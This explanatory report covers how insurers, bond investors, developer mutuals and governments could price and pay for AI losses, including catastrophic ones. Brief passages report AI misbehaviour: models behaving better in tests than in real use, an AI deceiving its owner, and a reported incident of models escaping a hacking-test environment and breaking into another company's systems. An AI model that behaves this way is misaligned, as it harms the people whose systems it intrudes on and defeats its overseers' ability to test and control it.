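An insurer could ask experts directly for a probability. They would disagree, and how the insurer combined their answers would matter as much as the answers themselves. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a certain AI disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%. The middle answer is 0.5%, but the average is 2.5%, and about four-fifths of that average comes from the most pessimistic expert. If the insurer considers all five equally credible, it should use the average to calculate its expected loss. The price then depends mostly on whether the insurer includes the most pessimistic expert.

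Past accuracy can't settle which forecaster's estimate to trust for a disaster that has never happened. If one forecaster puts the annual chance of a disaster at 0.5% and another at 2%, it would take about 200 years without one for the record to favour the first by 20 to 1. Forecasters can build a track record on smaller questions, such as how soon a model will pass a certain test, but skill at those may not carry over to rare disasters.

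Experiments can reduce uncertainty about one step in a disaster. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND study in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, some with the help of a language model. The model made little difference to how workable their plans were. An insurer could have used that result to lower its estimate of the risk from models of the time, but it is weak evidence about the far more capable models released since.

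### Testing the AI system instead

For ordinary AI losses, insurers can get pricing data by testing the system they are asked to cover. Trout and colleagues propose a formula that multiplies the cost of a failure by its probability and by how much the customer uses the system. The insurer then adjusts the result for the system's design, the customer's industry and accumulation risk, and divides by one minus the profit margin.

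Different tests supply different parts of the formula. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system do harm, indicates how bad a failure could be. Testers can also run a performance evaluation, giving the system realistic tasks and counting its mistakes, which indicates how often it fails.

Suppose an AI agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year. In a test with 10,000 realistic requests, it wrongly pays out five times, at an average cost of $200. The insurer should expect about 50 wrong payments a year, costing $10,000. It might multiply the expected cost by 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.2 for a risky industry and 1.3 for accumulation risk. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $15,600.

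Such tests measure the current system, which past claims can't do, and they can separate good risks from bad ones. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to make several companies' models reproduce copyrighted books. The results varied widely between models of similar ability and age, apparently because the companies' safeguards differed.

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has criticized benchmarks, a cheaper kind of test that gives every model the same fixed tasks and scores the answers. According to *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026), the broker argues that benchmarks show what a model can do under controlled conditions, but insurers need to know how it fails, how often, and whether many customers' systems would fail together. Developers also train models in ways that raise their scores, so the scores can overstate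 how reliable the models are in practice. If every developer aims at the same benchmarks, the models may become more alike, which would make shared failures more likely.

This is a strong objection to pricing from benchmarks, and Trout and colleagues largely agree with it. They think benchmarks are useful for a first sorting of customers but less useful for pricing a particular system. Gallagher Re wants tests with realistic inputs, deliberate attacks and repeated checks as models change, and Trout and colleagues recommend something similar.

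Neither kind of test is much use for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. If a system completes 10,000 test runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a billion uses would take about three billion runs without a failure. Red teams can look for dangerous failures directly, but they find only those they think to look for, and a model might behave better in a test than in real use. Most of the catastrophe risk falls under the formula's adjustment for accumulation, where Trout and colleagues say the uncertainty is greatest.

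They are more hopeful about the precedent of nuclear power. They write that by the 1970s insurers were pricing nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy, despite having very little data. The insurers employed engineers to inspect each plant, and premiums could vary by about 40% depending on what the engineers found. But a reactor changes little from one year to the next. Trout and colleagues estimate that a cycle of development, use and learning takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with about 50 years for nuclear plants. The short cycle helps insurers learn about common failures quickly, but inspections also go out of date quickly.

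### Pricing a $10 billion layer

An insurer could not use any of these methods to determine whether the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1%, 0.5% or 2%. How much this uncertainty matters depends on how much capital the insurer must hold.

The table covers a layer that pays either nothing or its full $10 billion. It first uses Kreps's load with the earlier z of 3.1, a required yield of 12% and a correlation of 1, so the reinsurer gets no discount for diversification. The last column instead assumes that the premium and the investors' capital must together cover the $10 billion. Amounts are in millions of dollars and ignore expenses and investment income.

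| Yearly chance of total loss | Expected loss | Kreps's load | Premium with Kreps's load | Premium with capital for the full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 105 | 115 | 1,080 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 234 | 284 | 1,116 |
| 2% | 200 | 465 | 665 | 1,250 |

With Kreps's load, the premium at a probability of 2% is almost six times the premium at 0.1%. But these premiums wouldn't ensure that the reinsurer could pay the claim. At 0.5%, the premium and the extra capital behind it come to about $2.2 billion, so a reinsurer with no other money could pay less than a quarter of the claim. Kreps's formula has this weakness with any very large contract.

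A buyer or regulator might therefore insist on the full $10 billion. If the probability of a loss is 0.5%, the premium must cover the expected loss of $50 million plus 12% of the money investors put up, which is $10 billion minus the premium. That comes to about $1.1 billion, or 22 times the expected loss.

The exact probability now hardly affects the price. Raising it twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%, raises the premium by only 16%. At 0.5%, halving the probability would save the buyer $22 million a year, while halving the required yield, to 6%, would save about $500 million. An insurer that had no idea which of the three probabilities was right could weight them equally and charge about $1.15 billion. If the $10 billion earned 4% a year in safe bonds, the premium at 0.5% would fall to about $760 million, a much larger change than most corrections to the probability would make.

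An insurer can therefore price a rare disaster without a good estimate of its probability. But that uncertainty could make investors demand a higher return. If they wanted 20% instead of 12%, the insurer with no idea of the probability would have to charge about $1.74 billion. Gallagher Re warns of this kind of extra charge when developers restrict access to their most capable models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, because insurers can't evaluate those models independently.

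### What developers know and insurers don't

A frontier developer knows the results of its own safety tests, how often its safeguards fail and what its next model can do. An insurer that charges every developer the same price may attract mainly the riskiest ones.

Suppose nine developers each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion claim, and a tenth developer has a 2% chance. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges each one the average expected loss of $29 million, plus a load. The nine safer developers know their own expected loss is only $10 million each, and some may decide not to buy. If all nine leave, the insurer has one customer, with an expected loss of $200 million.

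The usual remedy is to give discounts to companies that allow deeper inspection. Trout and colleagues recommend this but acknowledge that it creates security risks for the developer. A developer may also worry that a written record of its safety problems will help victims sue. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers bury damaging information for that reason. Doing so here would make it even harder for insurers to assess the risk.

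### Disasters that somebody causes on purpose

Insurers can cover deliberate harm if the policyholder didn't intend it. Burglary insurance works because thousands of burglars act separately, so the yearly number of burglaries is fairly stable. An AI-assisted biological attack might depend on the decisions of a handful of people. Its probability could change quickly if one group recruited a skilled scientist or somebody found a way around a model's safeguards.

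Attackers also respond to defences, which hurricanes don't. If one developer improves its safeguards, an attacker can switch to a competitor's model. The first developer's risk falls while the competitor's rises, so an insurer that covers both may gain little.

Insurance can encourage crime, because criminals may demand larger ransoms from companies that have cover. This is one reason Trout and colleagues expect insurers to always struggle with criminal misuse of AI. It matters less for terrorists who want to kill people rather than extort money. For terrorism, the harder problem is estimating how many people want to carry out such an attack and could do so with a model's help.

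Many policies exclude intentional harm, so it is also unclear whether they would cover harm by an AI system that deceives its owner. Trout and colleagues argue that traditional policies don't adequately address harm that an agent causes against its developer's wishes. Unless the contract specifies whether such harm is covered, the insurer can't be sure which disasters it is pricing.

### Who would be liable?

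An insurer that covers a developer's liability pays only if the developer is liable. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.5%. If there is a 20% chance that a court would hold the developer liable, the insurer's yearly chance of paying is 0.1%. If there is an 80% chance, it is 0.4%. Uncertainty about the law can therefore change the expected loss by a factor of four, even if everyone agrees on how likely a disaster is.

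After an AI-assisted attack, a court would have to decide whether the model made a real difference, whether the developer took reasonable care, and how much blame belongs to the attacker. Some legal scholars favour strict liability for certain AI catastrophes, which would make the developer pay whether or not it had been careless. Trout and colleagues write that this would let insurers concentrate on technical risk instead of legal risk. Strict liability would probably raise the expected loss but make it easier to estimate.

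### Is a very high price still a price?

An insurer could respond to all these problems by charging far more than any plausible expected loss. In principle, a high enough premium makes up for almost any error in the estimated probability. The terrorism market is some evidence for this. According to the U.S. Treasury, insurers other than captives earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025, despite having very few past attacks to learn from.

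But buyers accepted those prices because they were low. In 2025, terrorism cover made up about 1.2% of what American insurers charged for the commercial policies in the program. Insurers also don't have to charge in full for the largest losses, because the government has promised to share them.

A developer asked to pay $1.1 billion a year for $10 billion of cover would compare the price with its own estimate of the risk. If it put the chance of disaster at 0.1% a year, it would expect to get back an average of $10 million a year. It might still buy the policy if it feared bankruptcy, but its shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so much of the benefit of a very large policy would go to victims of the disaster. The developers most willing to pay would also tend to be those that knew they were dangerous. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of ordinary businesses in which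 more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra for cover designed for generative AI. That shows demand, but not for a policy that costs 22 times its expected loss.

A rough price is much more workable for a small policy. Suppose a reinsurer sells $100 million of cover with a 0.5% chance of a total loss. Its existing book is unrelated to AI and has a standard deviation of $100 million. Kreps's formula gives a premium of about $0.6 million, of which $0.5 million is expected loss. The reinsurer could charge five times as much to allow for error in its estimate, and the customer would still pay about 3% of the limit, compared with 11% for the fully funded $10 billion layer.

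## What AI losses do insurers cover now, and how much could they pay?

As of late 2026, policies written specifically for AI pay at most about $50 million per customer, so a $100 million policy would be unusually large. If an AI failure caused heavy losses today, most of the insurance money would come from older policies that don't mention AI, which insurers have begun to rewrite. Reinsurers have enough capital to pay for a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars, but so far they have offered very little of it to cover AI losses.

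### Cover under older policies

Suppose an engineering firm uses an AI model to design a balcony, and the balcony collapses. The firm's liability policy may well pay for the injuries, because it covers design errors however the firm made them. This is silent cover, which means the policy neither names nor excludes AI losses. Affirmative cover names AI losses and has its own terms and limit. The broker Aon estimates that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risk, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

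Insurers have mostly not charged for this risk. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price it. Many insurers also don't know how large the risk is. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market in mid-2025 and found that most answers rested on opinion, because insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI.

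It is also unclear how much silent cover would pay. The Geneva Association published a table, adapted from Aon's work, that compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, cover is available in only 13, limited in nine and excluded in 90. CSIS interprets the table as showing what insurers don't cover, but the 90 exclusions exaggerate the gap because a business needs only one of its policies to pay for a loss. For example, it can rely on general liability insurance for injuries and cyber insurance for data breaches. Some AI losses, however, are excluded under all eight kinds of insurance.

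Older exclusions can also block an AI claim. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* advises policyholders to worry more about broad exclusions for cyber incidents, professional services or intellectual property than about new AI exclusions, which few policies contain so far. Under silent cover, an insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced, and a customer who expected to be covered may have to go to court.

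### The new exclusions

Many US insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. In July 2025, ISO published generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026.

| Form | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
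| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, such as libel |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a company's products or finished work |

The forms are short and broad. *Exclusion* (2025), the full text of Insurance Services Office (ISO) form CG 40 48, is one page long. It defines generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text and code. This definition seems to include any AI agent built on a language model, although ISO is considering separate exclusions for agents.

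The words "arising out of" matter as much as the definition. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one cost estimate. If that estimate contributed to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. The insurer W.R. Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It bars claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation of using AI might be enough to remove the cover.

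Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, and 2,369 of them were already in force. A year earlier there had been none. The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from business policies.

These figures count permissions to use the exclusions, and an insurer that files the same form in forty states presumably adds forty records. They don't show how many customers have lost cover. AIG, for example, has permission but told regulators it had no plans to use the exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The broker Gallagher reports in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies. The forms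 apply to general liability insurance, so they don't change cyber policies, which carry much of the exposure to a model failure.

Insurers have understandable reasons for wanting the option to exclude AI risks. US lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in the last of those years, though they started from a very low number. The sums involved range from the C$812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors for copyright infringement. Lam argues that an underwriter who can't exclude a risk may refuse to insure the customer at all.

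Competition may slow the spread of AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insisted. Marsh places billions of dollars of business, so insurers have reason to take the threat seriously. But clients can switch only while some insurers still offer the cover, and a large AI loss could lead all of them to withdraw it at about the same time.

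### Policies that name AI

A business that loses its silent cover could try to buy affirmative cover instead. Insurers sell it either as an addition to an existing policy, often with a low sublimit, or as a separate policy for failures such as false model outputs, leaked data and copyright infringement. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. According to CSIS, the highest limits on the market are $25 million to $50 million per customer.

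Small businesses may find no suitable insurance for AI losses. When insurers removed cyber losses from general liability policies, customers could already buy separate cyber insurance. Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI insurance for building contractors among policies with terms reviewed by state regulators.

A policy with "AI" in its name can also cover less than an old policy that doesn't mention it. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a model the customer has declared in advance, and only for its declared purpose. Since developers replace their models every few months, a customer could lose cover through an ordinary upgrade. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. A strict reading could exclude every large language model, because nobody can fully explain how one arrives at a given answer.

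These policies are still useful beyond the money they pay, because each one gives insurers a price, a set of test results and eventually some claims they can attribute to AI. Trout and colleagues think this information may matter more at present than the cover itself. An insurer that excludes AI losses learns nothing about them, because it has no reason to study them.

### What a frontier developer can buy

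Companies that build the most capable models face much larger potential losses but don't have much more insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that sources disputed the figure, so the true amount may be lower. Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't pay all of its $1.5 billion settlement.

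People who sell this insurance say it is in short supply. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers want billions of dollars of liability cover and can afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer, the head of Marsh's broking business, says there is too little capacity for every part of the risk, though he says this is changing. Both would profit from a larger market, but their statements are credible here because a broker that could find billions of dollars of cover would be earning commission on it.

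Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company wrote that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". In another passage, which National Law Review quotes, Anthropic calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and warns that it may be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

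A securities filing is weak evidence about how much insurers could pay. Companies list every serious risk they can think of, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one, and the warning includes no dollar figure. The filing does show that one of the most likely buyers isn't counting on insurance to pay for a catastrophe.

For now, a developer's own money is the main protection. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026, according to company figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That total is more than 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. But Anthropic has promised to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. After a disaster, victims could have to compete with its suppliers for the same money while its revenue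 was falling.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. A captive can set money aside for claims and buy reinsurance, but without reinsurance the parent company still bears the whole loss.

AI developers' contracts can set low limits on their liability. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A business that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI, unless an exception applies, such as the one for intellectual property claims. The cap does not limit claims by people who never signed the contract, and they would be most of the victims of an epidemic or an attack on a power grid.

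### The largest policies for a single risk

Insurers sell far more than $300 million of cover to one customer when they know the risk well. For instance, a large company can buy several billion dollars of property insurance through a tower, a stack of layers in which each insurer takes a modest share.

| Cover for one customer or site | Amount |
|---|---|
| Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models | Up to $50 million |
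| OpenAI's reported AI cover | Up to $300 million |
| Private liability cover for a US nuclear plant | About $500 million |
| Property cover on the World Trade Center in 2001 | About $3.5 billion |

The World Trade Center policy shows how much the market can cover when a risk is familiar. About two dozen insurers shared it, believing they were covering office buildings against fire and similar hazards. Nuclear insurance is a less encouraging guide for AI. Insurers have inspected and covered American reactors for almost seventy years, with few large claims, yet private liability cover for a plant is still only about $500 million. This suggests that OpenAI's $300 million is closer than it first appears to a normal limit for a technology that could cause a catastrophe.

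### How much could private insurers pay in total?

Global reinsurance capital came to about $790 billion in March 2026, including money from investors in catastrophe bonds. Reinsurers could pay far less than that for one AI disaster, because the same money also has to cover claims from hurricanes, earthquakes, deaths and lawsuits. A reinsurer with heavy losses would fall below its regulator's capital requirements, its credit rating would drop and customers would leave long before it ran out of money. Some of the $790 billion also belongs to companies that don't cover technology risks.

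Swiss Re's figures suggest how much a reinsurer will risk on one event. Its solvency figures imply about $43 billion of capital. The table shows the one-in-200 losses given earlier as percentages of that capital, and the same percentages applied to the whole industry.

| Disaster | Swiss Re's loss | Share of its capital | Same share of $790 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic hurricane | $7.6 billion | 18% | $140 billion |
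| Californian earthquake | $4.9 billion | 11% | $90 billion |
| Lethal pandemic | $3.6 billion | 8% | $66 billion |

Reinsurers risk 18% of their capital on Atlantic hurricanes because they have good models, a century of records and high premiums. They have none of these for AI, and an AI failure could also cause losses in their cyber business and investments. A cautious reinsurer might risk 2% to 5% of its capital on AI. Across the reinsurance industry, which has $790 billion of capital, that would be about $16 billion to $40 billion. The 2% to 5% range is an assumption, and not every reinsurer would take part, but insurers that deal directly with customers would also pay part of the losses from their own capital, which is not included in the $790 billion.

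The result is close to Trout and colleagues' earlier judgment that private insurers could pay, with some strain, for disasters in the low tens of billions of dollars. Past disasters also support that judgment. The September 11 attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion at the time, or around $60 billion in today's money, mostly under policies whose premiums included nothing for terrorism. Hurricane Katrina, the most expensive disaster insurers have faced, cost them about $65 billion in 2005, or roughly $100 billion today. The industry as a whole paid both times, though some companies failed or left the market after each disaster.

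Those totals were spread over many policies, so they don't mean that one AI developer could buy $30 billion of cover. Price is another obstacle, because a fully funded $10 billion layer would cost $1.1 billion a year, as calculated earlier, and at that rate $30 billion would cost more than $3 billion a year.

Silent cover creates the opposite problem, because insurers could owe more than they would have agreed to cover. In the earlier example, 10,000 policyholders with limits of $10 million each could claim $100 billion after a single failure. That is more than twice the top of the estimate for the whole reinsurance industry, and insurers would have taken on the risk without deciding to. Exclusions and sublimits are a reasonable response, even though they leave customers worse off.

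### Could limits reach billions of dollars by 2030?

Trout and colleagues believe that businesses using AI agents could have towers of affirmative cover worth billions of dollars by 2030. At today's highest limit of $50 million per insurer, a $2 billion tower would need forty insurers. The capital for one tower is easy to find, since $2 billion is about a quarter of 1% of global reinsurance capital. Capital for fifty towers would be much harder to find if the insured companies all depended on the same model, because one failure could then cost $100 billion.

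The forecast holds only if insurers cooperate closely. They would need to pool their records of AI incidents, build catastrophe models for AI, and agree on safety standards and policy wording. They would also have to test customers' systems regularly and keep enough evidence to investigate failures. Each part is worth little without the others. Insurers can't build a catastrophe model without incident data, for example, or enforce an exclusion without logs. Each company would therefore prefer to let its rivals pay for the early work. Insurers have overcome this problem before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories, which still tests electrical equipment for fire risk.

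Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and the 2030 target is only a few years away. The target is more plausible for some losses than for others. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures at the company that supplies the model until they can manage the risk of one failure causing many claims at once. A $2 billion policy with that exclusion could cover losses from an agent that mishandles one company's accounts, but not from a supplier's faulty update that disrupts thousands of companies. Trout and colleagues expect governments to provide most of the cover for societal-scale disasters.

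Several of the people behind this forecast would gain from it, so it is best read as a plan by people who want the market to exist. The lead author and two others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also maintains one of the safety standards that insurers might adopt, a conflict the report discloses. Other authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the brokers Aon and Tysers. Their view that private insurers can't carry the largest risks could also serve their interests, because a government promise to pay for those would make insurance for smaller risks easier to sell.

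### When cover disappears after a disaster

A disaster can also lead insurers to withdraw cover from businesses it didn't damage. Before September 11, 2001, American property policies generally covered terrorism without naming it. Afterwards, insurers rushed to exclude it. Banks required developers to insure their buildings against terrorism, so some large construction projects stopped when developers could no longer get that cover.

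Airlines had even less time. Within a week of the attacks, their insurers gave seven days' notice that they would sharply cut cover for people and property on the ground. Airlines needed that cover to satisfy their lenders and the companies that leased them aircraft. The US government had already halted flights for security reasons, and governments replaced most of the missing cover before the notice ran out, so Trout and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that the loss of cover grounded commercial aviation.

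Nobody has measured how much of the economic damage came from the loss of insurance. Lost economic output made up most of the total cost of the attacks, and Trout and colleagues attribute most of that loss to fear, which kept people from travelling and spending. The withdrawal of insurance probably added somewhat to the damage.

An example from the oil trade isolates the effect of insurance a little better, because no attack had scared shipowners away. In 2012, American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so shipowners stopped taking the cargo even though their ships could still sail, and Iran's exports fell steeply. Other sanctions took effect around the same time and must have contributed to the fall.

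The same thing could happen with AI, because many companies won't deal with a supplier that can't prove it is insured. Suppose a faulty model caused $20 billion of losses. Insurers would probably exclude AI at the next renewal, even for customers that used a different model. A software company whose product contains an AI agent would then have to switch the agent off or lose clients who require insurance. Pausing the faulty model would be sensible, but exclusions that treat every AI system alike, as the current forms do, would cause avoidable damage by pushing companies to switch off other models too.

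Insurers could withdraw AI cover faster than they withdrew terrorism cover. They can already use approved exclusion forms in almost every state, and most policies come up for renewal within a year. If insurers added the exclusions gradually before any disaster, businesses would at least have time to look for other cover, and insurers would face fewer claims for risks they hadn't priced when the disaster came.

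## Can bonds, mutual insurers or governments carry the rest?

If reinsurers put up $16 billion to $40 billion for one AI disaster, most of the damage from a $100 billion disaster would go unpaid. Researchers have suggested raising the rest from bond investors, AI developers as a group, or governments. Bonds would probably supply a few billion dollars at most in the next several years. Developers could supply tens of billions, but one disaster could leave them all short of money at once. Only a government could reliably pay for losses beyond that, and researchers disagree about how it could do so without rewarding careless developers.

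### Catastrophe bonds for AI

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil proposed catastrophe bonds for AI disasters. An AI developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell bonds to investors and keep their money in safe assets as collateral. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If no disaster happened before the bond matured, the investors would get their money back. If one did, some or all of the collateral would go toward the damage.

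The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the collateral each year. Investors usually want a margin of several times the expected loss, and more for risks they don't understand well, so the proposal adds four to six times the expected loss. The coupon is therefore between 10% and 14% of the collateral. The earlier price for a fully funded $10 billion layer falls within this range. It was 12.5% of the limit when the chance of a total loss was 2%.

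The first bonds would be small. If five developers each paid $10 million a year in coupons, the combined $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made developers buy this cover. At the same coupon rate, $5 billion of bonds would cost developers $500 million to $700 million a year, and a $100 billion bond would cost at least $10 billion a year.

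Catastrophe bonds are expensive partly because each is fully backed by collateral that can't support other contracts, whereas a reinsurer's capital backs many contracts at once. In return, victims can count on the money being there when they need it. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Cyber risk is more like AI risk than hurricane risk is, so the market for AI bonds might also stay small for a long time.

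According to the AI Frontiers proposal, even a failed bond sale would be useful, because it would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse to buy because they couldn't judge the risk. Developers know far more about their models than investors do, and Trout and colleagues point out that somebody would still have to do the costly work of assessing those models.

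### Deciding when a bond pays

A bond needs a trigger, which is the condition that releases the collateral. Reti and Weil discuss three kinds.

| Trigger | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Matches what the developer owes | Victims and investors may wait years |
| A measurable event happens, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set amount | Pays quickly | The event may not match the damage |
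| Total AI losses across the industry pass a set amount | Avoids disputes over which company is to blame | Developers share the cost of one another's failures, so each has less reason to be careful |

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it would be to choose a measurable event to trigger a bond. OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. CSIS reports that neither this nor similar incidents that summer caused substantial real-world harm. A bond that paid whenever an AI system broke into another company would have severe basis risk, meaning that its payouts could differ greatly from the actual losses. It might have paid its full amount for the July incident, but it would pay nothing if a terrorist made a pathogen with a chatbot's advice, because the chatbot would only have answered questions.

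Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers. A measurable event would move the money into escrow, and a court would later decide whether to release it. That would prevent most mistaken payments, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

Even familiar insurance wording can lead to long disputes. After the NotPetya attack in 2017, Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. The first payout triggers for AI risks would use wording that no court had interpreted.

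### Would bond investors be free of AI risk?

Investors like hurricane bonds because storms have little to do with share prices. Reti and Weil acknowledge that AI bonds would lack this advantage, since a disaster large enough to trigger one would probably make AI shares fall too. They suggest that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares.

A full hedge would be hard to afford. Suppose an investor buys $10 million of AI bonds and expects a disaster to cut AI share prices by 30%. To make up for losing the $10 million, the investor would have to bet about $33 million against those shares. If the shares rose 20% in an ordinary year, the bet would lose $6.7 million, while the bonds would pay $1.4 million at most. Options that pay only after a steep fall would avoid such large losses, but their cost would use up part of the coupon. Each hedge also needs somebody to take the other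 side, so the risk stays in the financial system.

Many large investors already hold a lot of AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the top AI-related companies produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. A pension fund that owned both an index of American shares and AI bonds would lose money on both in an AI disaster. Investors with few technology shares would be the most suitable buyers, but there may not be enough of them to keep the coupon at 10%.

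### A mutual insurer owned by developers

Developers could also insure one another. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Members would pay premiums into a common fund used to pay their claims. After a very large loss, a mutual can usually ask its members for more money. The proposed mutual would also enforce safety standards, review incidents and pay for safety research.

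The main model for an AI mutual is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which American nuclear operators own. Trout and colleagues credit it with an important role in the industry's self-regulation. But NEIL is a limited guide to how an AI mutual could pay for losses, because it mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of lost power. Harm to the public falls under a separate law. An AI mutual would have to cover harm to the public, which could be far larger than any damage to a developer's own property.

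Trout and colleagues want ordinary insurers and reinsurers to take part, as they do at NEIL, but don't expect them to supply most of the money. The largest developers could supply a good deal. Anthropic alone had about $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, though it had promised its suppliers much more than that. If five developers each paid in $1 billion a year, the mutual would have $25 billion after five years, before interest and claims.

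### Can a few developers insure one another?

Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance per year of a $10 billion claim. Each would need $10 billion on its own to meet the one-in-200 standard. If the claims are independent, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 0.1%, so a mutual of all five can meet the standard with $10 billion in total, or $2 billion from each member. A mutual with 100 such members would need only $400 million from each.

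The saving disappears if one failure produces claims against all five developers. The mutual then needs $50 billion, or $10 billion from each member, which is what each would need alone. This could happen if one method of getting around safeguards worked on every developer's models, or if a court ruling made all of them liable for the same practice. If a shared failure had a 0.2% chance per year, the mutual could meet the one-in-200 standard with $10 billion and still owe $50 billion about once in 500 years.

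In many of the worst scenarios, such as a terrorist attack planned with one company's model, only one developer would face claims, but all the mutual's members could become less able to pay at the same time. Trout and colleagues expect an AI disaster to damage the reputation of every frontier developer, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident hurt the whole nuclear industry. After that accident, other utilities could keep selling electricity to customers who had few alternatives. AI developers, by contrast, might lose customers and investors within weeks, just as the mutual asked them for billions of dollars.

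A mutual can avoid this problem by collecting the money in advance and keeping it in government bonds. But developers want to spend their cash on computing power, and a fund of $25 billion would take years to build. A less serious failure might help the other members, since customers who left one developer would probably switch to another. The mutual would therefore work best for disasters that discredit one developer without frightening people away from AI.

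The mutual would also need the riskiest developers to join. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) warns that calls for the AI industry to regulate itself will fail unless all the big companies take part. Careful developers may not want to share losses with careless ones, who may not want to submit to inspections. If the riskiest developer stayed out, the fund might not cover the most likely disaster.

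### Making developers pay for one another

A law could make developers share losses whether or not they formed a mutual. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers must pay the rest. Similarly, when an insurer fails, American states make the surviving insurers pay many of its claims.

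For example, if a developer with $30 billion caused $100 billion of damage, its rivals would owe $70 billion between them. Each rival's share would depend on its risk, as estimated by a formula that might use its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to measure, but they mostly reflect a developer's size, so a large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one.

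Developers might take more risks if their rivals had to pay for the consequences. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has paid everything it has. This is a good answer because the developer's shareholders would lose as much as they would under current law. Friedman also argues that developers can already take risks at other people's expense, since victims bear any loss that a bankrupt company can't pay. Under the proposal, rivals would bear that loss instead, and they are better placed than victims to object beforehand.

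Friedman worries, though, that the responsible developer might be the company best able to prevent further harm, so bankrupting it could be a mistake. A law could instead make the rivals pay for losses above a fixed amount and treat their payments as loans to the responsible developer. That would weaken the answer to the first worry, because the developer might survive on its rivals' money.

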